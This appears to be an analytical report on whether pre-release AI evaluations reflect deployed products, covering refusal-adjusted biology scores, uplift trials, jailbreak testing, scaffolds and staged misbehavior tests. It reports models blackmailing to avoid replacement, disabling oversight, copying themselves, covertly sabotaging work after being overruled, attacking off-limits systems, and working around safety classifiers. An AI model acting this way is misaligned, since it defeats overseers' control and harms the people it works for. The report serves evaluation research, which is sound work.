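Refusals can make a score misleading even when the elicitation is otherwise good. One test in the Astra system card has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which people usually learn by working in a lab or knowing others in the field. OpenAI built the test with Gryphon Scientific and never published it, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The threshold is 80%, or 48 questions, a baseline based on the experts' most common answer to each question.

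Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, a score of 63.33%. It refused 16 questions or gave a safe but incomplete answer, and it got the other six wrong. OpenAI counts refusals and incomplete answers as successes, which raises the total to 54, or 90%. The nonprofit SecureBio excluded refused questions in its own tests of Astra. Its method would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86%. The raw score is well below the threshold, and both corrected scores are above it, so Astra crosses the threshold only if the score is corrected for refusals and incomplete answers.

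Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach 80%. Random guessing among the four options would get about four right, for a total of 42, or 70%. If Astra did as well on the refused questions as on the ones it attempted (86%), it would get about 14 right. That rate is too high if the refused questions were also the hardest. Giving the same questions to a helpful-only version would be a more direct check.

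OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in reported scores to safety training. The adjusted score is a cautious upper limit on what a model could do if it didn't refuse, but it is a poor way to compare models that refuse at different rates.

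This case is unusual among the card's four tests for High biological capability, as the same calculation for each test shows. The column that excludes refusals is calculated from the other two scores.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
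| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Two of the four test results are above their thresholds on raw scores, and the tacit-knowledge result joins them after OpenAI's correction. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, though it is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge and unpublished-protocol tests because models may be too close to the maximum score for the results to be very useful.

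### When removing refusals makes little difference

The Critical threshold in biology covers models that can help experts develop a dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI gives scores for both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions of Astra on the three new tests for this level.

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
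| Effects of mutations on the human protein SHP2 (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations arising in viruses that infect bacteria, and in their hosts' DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only model did slightly better on two of the tests and worse on SHP2. If refusals had been hiding much ability, it should have been clearly ahead on all three. The SHP2 result may be chance variation, or the extra training may have slightly reduced the model's skill. Either way, a helpful-only model doesn't always score higher. For SHP2, OpenAI's results table uses the higher of the two scores, which is sensible for a lower bound.

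Neither version came close to a threshold on these tests. Astra came nearest on the fourth test, which involves predicting which variants of a virus shell will package successfully. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. The thresholds are uncertain. For the three tests in the table, OpenAI says setting a threshold is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

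SecureBio's outside tests showed more progress on some tasks. On six tasks that involved reproducing biological AI models from papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, the average score rose only from 0.726 to 0.728, but the helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that answer's efficiency and reliability, so it is unclear whether it would work in practice.

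### Scores that are too high

A success is evidence of ability only if the model succeeded in the way the test's designers intended. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, a model received five candidate proteins and had to find the ones that bind to a target. There was always exactly one, but the instructions omitted this. Some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true". A model that knew this could pick at random and be right about 20% of the time, and the threshold was only 30%. The leak doesn't appear to have helped the final version of Astra, which scored 0%.

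Models can also remember answers from training, or cheat. In one test of known software flaws, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw and used that one. OpenAI thinks such memories may have inflated Astra's score. According to R&D World, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before launch but could not produce a figure because the model cheated.

Test designers sometimes supply part of the solution on purpose. In that test of known flaws, the agent gets a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would have neither. A scaffold can give similar help if its prompts list the steps of an attack or its tools point to the right file. Whether this inflates the score depends on who is using the model, because an expert could write those prompts but a novice might not know that the steps exist.

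The test's target may also be easier than real ones. OpenAI notes that the software in this test keeps the usual protections of a release build where possible but isn't a full browser. In its coronavirus test, the model predicts results for existing viral proteins and doesn't have to design new ones. Automatic graders can also make a score overstate a model's ability. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test partly because another AI model scored the designs, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

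Most biological tests also leave out real-world steps. A low score on such a proxy is reassuring if nobody could cause the harm without the tested skill, the condition Barnett and Thiergart give. For a high score to be alarming, the skill must also be most of what an attacker lacks. OpenAI makes the first kind of argument about the SHP2 task. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably has limited ability to do that. OpenAI could infer much less from a good score, since a designer would still have to come up with the protein and make it.

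Question-and-answer benchmarks leave out the most, and they are common. In the model cards reviewed by Epoch AI, a research group, they made up around half of OpenAI's biological-risk evaluations and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that models quickly reach the top of these benchmarks, but that the implications for actual risk are uncertain.

### What the model adds to existing tools

A model can perform a dangerous task well and still make little difference if the people who would misuse it could do the task without it. CSIS compares an attacker's resources, such as expertise, money, materials and equipment, to rungs already in place on a ladder. A model adds certain rungs, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. A model that leaves a novice far from a working weapon may still give a well-equipped laboratory the one thing it lacked.

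Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose uplift studies to measure how much a model adds to what people can do. They divide the performance of people with the model by that of people with only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means it makes people five times as successful. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. They also recommend running the model alone to find out whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

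Access to AI models greatly improves novices' performance on computer-based biology questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer about fourfold. Researchers have found it much harder to detect an effect on laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial that CSIS cited. The novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that model the essential steps of building a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76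 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group still got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

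Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance what size of effect would be worrying (their example is fivefold), then check whether the data rule it out. Hong and colleagues' interval rules out a fivefold effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but not a doubling.

Later analysis makes the result less reassuring about newer models, because it suggests that a lack of hands-on skill explains less of the novices' failure than it had seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and lab notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong DNA fragments, and only 29 used the right fragments and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the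 hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%.

The models often gave bad advice on choosing the fragments, a purely computational step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This suggests that a new trial would find more uplift, though better advice doesn't guarantee better lab work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own and colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, which would mean that inexperience was never a strong safeguard.

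Trials have another weakness as safety evidence. In METR (2026), a METR researcher who worked on the study points out that it measured the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The trial cost $1.9 million, the researcher reports, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster benchmarks run in between. That would mean accepting some extra risk for a few months, which may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards.

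For Astra, a trial with novices bears mainly on the High threshold, which concerns help for novices with known threats. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its decision to treat the model as High. The Critical threshold concerns experts and autonomous work, and the METR researcher expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

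## Misbehavior that appears only in staged tests

Developers also test models for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users or attacking systems without permission. They usually write a scenario that gives the model a chance to misbehave, then run it many times.

### Why tendencies transfer differently

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but the risk from a tendency depends on how often the product misbehaves across all the situations in which it is used. To predict that, a developer would multiply the rate of misbehavior in each situation by how often the situation arises, then add up the results. A staged test measures the rate in one situation but not how often that situation arises.

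Suppose a scenario provokes blackmail in 96% of test runs but arises only once in ten million real tasks. Over ten million tasks, the product would attempt blackmail about once, while a more ordinary fault that appears in 0.1% of tasks would occur 10,000 times. The blackmail could still be the more serious problem if a single case did enough damage.

Elicitation therefore affects the two kinds of test differently. A hacking task solved with a better scaffold still counts as solved. But when testers rewrite a scenario until the model behaves badly, they may have found a general tendency or only a prompt that produces that behavior.

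In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from AISI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a model's abilities from its tendencies. A model might try to avoid being shut down without knowing how, or be able to do it when told to but never try otherwise. They consider an ability without the tendency a lesser risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is less reassuring about misuse than about a model acting on its own, because a criminal can also give it instructions.

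### The blackmail experiments

The best-known staged test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. Each model played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company that could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the company's emails that the firm was turning away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a model with the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

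Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was out of reach. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models, then tried a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement model had the same priorities as Alex. These are the blackmail rates for some of the models:

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
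|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

Blackmail rates, even those of zero, depend on the prompt's wording. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate in the main version of the test from 0 to 12%. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two other prohibitions, cut its rate from 96% to 37%.

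Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, had run similar tests on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The tests looked for scheming, which Apollo defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), Apollo gave the model a command-line task and told it to strongly pursue a particular goal. The model then came across clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It secretly altered data to suit its own goal in 19% of runs, tried to disable oversight in 5%, and tried to copy itself over a replacement model in 2%, while GPT-4o did none of these things.

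When Apollo gave o1 the goal without the strong instruction, data manipulation fell to 6% and attempts to disable oversight to 1% or less. OpenAI noted that Apollo had designed the scenarios to test whether o1 could scheme, so they didn't necessarily represent typical use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a later joint study, counted any deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information and found it in simulations with o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

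### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, in which researchers unknowingly cued the animals to make the signs they hoped to see. They argue that many scheming scenarios similarly prompt the bad behavior. A model with two conflicting instructions has to go against one of them, and the result sounds sinister mainly because of the story around it. It would seem harmless if a model told to recommend one dessert wavered after learning that another was better.

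In their view, the blackmail study shows that models can behave harmfully but reveals little about how often this would happen in a less contrived setting. They ask for control conditions, counts instead of anecdotes, and experiments that vary how direct or contradictory the instructions are.

Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that real deployments usually offer more options and that putting the affair and the threat so close together may have prompted models to use everything in the story. But the control version also gave models sensitive personal information, and none of them used it for blackmail, so a secret alone was not enough to prompt it. Anthropic had tuned the scenario on two Claude models, but most of the others still blackmailed at high rates. A user could also easily give an agent a strong goal, such as succeeding at all costs, without wanting it to disable oversight.

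Later work at Anthropic supports both sides. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that Claude 4 treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the critics' suspicion that the models were playing a role.

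However, Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem to a real gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. That gap could affect an agent in situations unrelated to blackmail. The scenario was a poor guide to how often Claude would blackmail anyone, but it led Anthropic to this weakness in Claude's training.

### What newer models do

A lower score on an old scenario doesn't necessarily mean the problem has gone away. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in three staged tests, which lowered its average rate of misbehavior on the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. Training on examples so similar to the tests didn't reduce misalignment on broader measures, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which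 had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

Another kind of training, on examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, generalized better. It improved results on the staged tests as much as the earlier training did, with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

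New scenarios still provoke misbehavior. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly replaced a key file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to succeed while doing nothing. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although all those with published counts sometimes openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

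Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had searched for failures and refined the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, the top of the 95% confidence interval.

Behavior also varied between runs. In one run of a scenario about a founder closing his company, GPT-5.5 removed a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder from a spreadsheet but refused to falsify the board minutes. In another, it refused to send investors a misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice but then, against the founder's wishes, warned the investors.

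Some recent problems involve a model trying too hard to finish its task. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for two later Anthropic models, gives the example of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers. OpenAI designed a test for a similar problem.

### OpenAI's honeypot test

A honeypot is a target planted to see who attacks it. OpenAI built its honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym compromised another organization's systems. OpenAI took the hardest of those exercises and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure outside the task. A well-behaved model should leave that infrastructure alone, even if it keeps failing the assigned problem.

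GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Both models ran without production safeguards, so the figures don't describe the products in normal use. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol attacked in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna attacked in 19.7%, and Astra again in none. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time, so it nearly always failed the task rather than attack the targets.

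On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added notes on what the result means. It had not built honeypot exercises to train Astra for this test, but it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks. The test was meant to show whether the effect of that training carried over. This makes Astra's zero more informative than Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, which followed training on close imitations of the blackmail test.

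The notes also say that a zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The test covers only two planted services, in unusually difficult hacking exercises. In another OpenAI test, most of the barriers were low-stakes, such as an access-denied error, and Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

An AISI test reported in the same card shows how much the setting matters. Astra faced simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get it accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

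### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. The instruction also seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it reached no conclusion, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or more in the ordinary versions of the test.

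Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because attacking a fake target harms nobody. In the AISI test, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger. AISI didn't know how much this suspicion influenced Astra. It also noted that other companies' models had acted against real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

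The honeypot result could be biased in the same way. OpenAI found that Sol sometimes reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed, so it may have made some of its attacks because it treated the target as part of the exercise. Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible.

A reassuring result can be hard to use when the model often recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, partly because its testing period was also short. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent behavior in real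 situations, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025).

Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition inside six open-weight models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate real users' messages from test questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best probe for every model scored above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognizing a test, and the probe's reading barely predicted which answers did.

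A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. The probe's success also doesn't prove that the model has recognized a test, because test questions may simply look different from ordinary chats. Summerfield and colleagues object to earlier research on related grounds, arguing that the ability to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations is different from knowing that one is being tested. However, Heidari and colleagues found that pushing some models' internal activity toward the "test" side made them mention evaluation more often, so the signal appears to have some influence on what they write.

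### Checks for relevance

Before applying a staged result to a product, a developer can check whether the behavior persists when the names, goal and cover story change but the temptation stays the same. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in a scenario about leaking company secrets. The model leaked secrets with every goal, but the rate ranged from 2% to 84%, so no single percentage describes how inclined it was to leak.

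Developers can also check whether the behavior occurs without instruction. *SchemeArena* (2026) does this systematically, with separate tests of what agents do voluntarily and what they can do with guidance. The blackmail table allows a rougher check. When the models had no assigned goal and their replacements shared their priorities, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero, while Opus 4's fell only to 86%. A company using GPT-4.1 could reasonably start by assigning goals carefully, but that would do little for Opus 4.

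The remaining check is whether the conditions that trigger the misbehavior could arise when people use the product. In the blackmail scenario, the agent must have access to private email, find a damaging secret, face imminent replacement and see no apparent alternative. Few users will ever create that combination. The honeypot's trigger is more common, because people often give coding agents tasks that are too hard for them. But the agent must also have access to a vulnerable system, and the product's safeguards must fail to stop it.

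An outsider can sometimes trigger the misbehavior. In the leaking scenario, the request came in an email claiming to be from a rival company, and the models had no specific evidence that it was genuine. Anyone who can write to an email agent could send such a message, so the rarity of such messages in normal use offers little protection.

A developer can estimate how often triggers for misbehavior arise by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given coding agents and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning suggested that it was aware of being evaluated, but the gap between the models remained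 when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs. OpenAI cautions that staff tasks differ from customers' tasks, so these rates are better evidence of the risk inside the company than of the risk from the released product.

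## How tested capabilities have reached users after release

A comparison between the system a company tested and the product it launched soon goes out of date. Users find ways past the safeguards, the developer adds tools, approved customers get versions with fewer restrictions, and weights sometimes become public. Each of these changes has given people abilities that the launch product lacked or blocked. Some took hours and others took months. There is much more evidence that people gained these abilities than that they caused harm with them.

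### Safeguards that red teams got past

Scores from a helpful-only model bear on the public product if users can get past the product's safeguards. Since 2023, AISI has been testing whether safeguards can be bypassed by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

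Some systems have become much harder to break. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests about biological misuse. Its experts got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. By then, several companies had added layers of protection, such as programs that monitor conversations in real time.

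Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, though. AISI's experts broke the same model's safeguards much faster on other subjects. Protection also varies between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said the team needed about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about five hours to break others. More capable models are not reliably better protected either. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

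A developer therefore can't discount every helpful-only score by the same amount. The public may need several hours of expert work to get at a model's biological knowledge, but can reach its hacking skills much more easily.

In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It then tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's July launch, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as developing exploits, and appeared not to lower its scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

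AISI had advantages a criminal wouldn't. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the conversation monitor's reasoning, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But many outsiders can try at once, and they can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale.

OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks shows how much safeguards outside the model can limit access to its capabilities. Without safeguards blocking its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks in a benchmark called CyberGym under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards active, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. The zero result applies only to this one jailbreak. OpenAI's monitoring system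 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak for Astra that both defeated the policies and kept the model's abilities intact. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Astra also refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were designed to beat earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra, but half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though it still set the classifiers to block some harmless requests because the model had become better at hacking.

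These results all come from people paid to find weaknesses, so they measure access rather than harm. AISI also notes that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer was accurate or usable by a novice.

### Tools added after launch

GPT-4 is an early example of a product that gained features of its test setup after release. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves. The testers put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The model failed, but the center couldn't fine-tune it and didn't test the final version.

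OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) also describes a chemistry test that used tools ChatGPT lacked. A tester connected the model to a literature search, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking which chemicals were on sale. This system started from a leukemia drug and found alternative compounds that the tester could buy.

Nine days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, including a web browser and a tool for running code. It gave them to a small group at first and to all paying subscribers about two months later. Sixteen days after GPT-4's release, an independent developer published Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that ran the model in a loop much like the one the testers had used.

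The scaffold arrived quickly, but models were slower to gain the ability to self-replicate. When AISI later ran 11 self-replication tests on models from different years, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests are simplified, and AISI thought models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had also seen no model try to replicate without being told to. In this case the missing scaffold was never the main obstacle, and a company that had treated its absence as a safeguard would have lost that safeguard after 16 days.

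For ordinary programming, scaffolds mattered more. AISI compared models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built, on the SWE-bench benchmark. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the minimal scaffold didn't match the best agent built on the previous generation. An evaluator who used a minimal scaffold on launch day could therefore have underestimated the model by more than a generation.

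AISI's more recent results show the two lines converging, which fits METR's finding that commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage over its own. But the benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference. AISI still raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points after working on its own hacking scaffold for two weeks. The new scaffold could also match a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens, so attackers with a good scaffold may need far fewer tokens than a standard test suggests.

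In February 2025, OpenAI warned in the system card for its research tool, deep research, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a web browser, a command line and research tools in one product. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

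The agent used a newly trained model as well as new tools, so the higher rating can't be attributed to the tools alone. The precaution also makes the outcome hard to interpret, because if no attack followed, the model may never have had the ability or the safeguards may have worked.

### Astra's always-on agents

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added a product called dots to the system card for Astra, which it had released 26 days earlier. Each dot is an agent with its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often delegates to other agents. Dots still run on Astra, but they can work for much longer than a normal session, and a new time-budget setting guides how long.

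OpenAI repeated several of its tests for bad tendencies after giving Astra a clock, the ability to wait, and simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year. In the honeypot test, Astra still made no confirmed attack. When a warning prohibited an action, it kept trying to get around the restriction in 15.0 to 17.2% of runs, compared with 17.4% in the original setup at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions that Astra may have engaged less with its tasks when it had a year to finish them.

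An always-on agent also reads more messages from strangers. In 100 runs, OpenAI sent dots a total of 16,600 malicious emails, mixed with twice as many harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

Persistence had its clearest effect when dots worked through a chain of related tasks with changing limits on what they were allowed to do. Monitors flagged 8.6% of samples for moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. A short test would have missed most of this problem, and OpenAI found it only because it built a new test for the new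 product.

For dangerous capabilities, however, OpenAI's appendix on dots gives no new scores and refers back to Astra's original ratings for both biology and hacking. That makes little difference for hacking, because Astra already had the highest rating. But in biology, Astra had scored below the Critical thresholds, and longer runs with more tools are the kind of change that OpenAI had said could reveal greater ability. Repeating a few of the biology tests with the dots scaffold would have shown whether the old scores still applied.

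All of these are tests from before the launch, so they can't show what dots have done for customers since.

### When attackers built the scaffold

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The attackers built their own framework around it, using mostly standard hacking tools, and misled the model about the purpose of the work. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few.

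Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at four to six important decision points in each operation. Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and spent ten days working out the extent of the operation.

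Anthropic had recently argued that models had become useful for real hacking operations, partly because its evaluations showed their hacking ability doubling in six months. The product lacked a system for running an attack from start to finish, and the users supplied one without the developer's help. This is the strongest case in the record for access-matched testing. A test with a purpose-built attack framework would have been close to what the group did, whereas testing Claude Code as a lone programmer would use it would have missed the risk.

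The case is weaker evidence of how much Claude added. A state-sponsored group can carry out espionage without AI, so Claude probably let a few people work faster and handle more targets. Anthropic's account also relies on its own records, and some security researchers complained that it included too little technical detail for them to check it.

### Fewer restrictions for approved customers

Developers sometimes choose to give customers a tested capability. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program offers security specialists a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which refuses fewer requests related to defensive work. OpenAI measured how often two models fully completed defensive tasks in the standard configuration and in Daybreak Blue.

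| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorized practice attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

In the standard configuration, Astra looks slightly worse than Sol at both tasks. Its greater skill shows only when the restrictions are relaxed. Daybreak Blue still keeps some limits, and under it Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of broader hacking requests, which fall outside the program's purpose.

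Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show a similar split. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers in its place, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on work such as exploit development. For approved customers, the results from Mythos 5, the less restricted configuration, count immediately.

Whether the test result also counts for people without approved access depends on how well the vetting works. OpenAI plans for threats that include stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Its figures measure what approved users can do, not how often they have misused their access.

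Vetting has failed before when a developer shared a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, but Meta could not withdraw the leaked copies, whereas OpenAI can close a Daybreak account.

### Weights that users can change

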